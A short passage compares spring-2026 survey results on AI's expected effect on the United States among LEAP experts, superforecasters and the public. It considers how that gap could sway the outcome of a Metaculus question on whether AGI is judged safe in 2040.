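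Experts and the public may also disagree. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. If that gap lasts, experts could judge AGI safe in 2040 while most of the public does not. The outcome of Question 1538 would then depend on whether Metaculus users' views were closer to those of the experts or the public.
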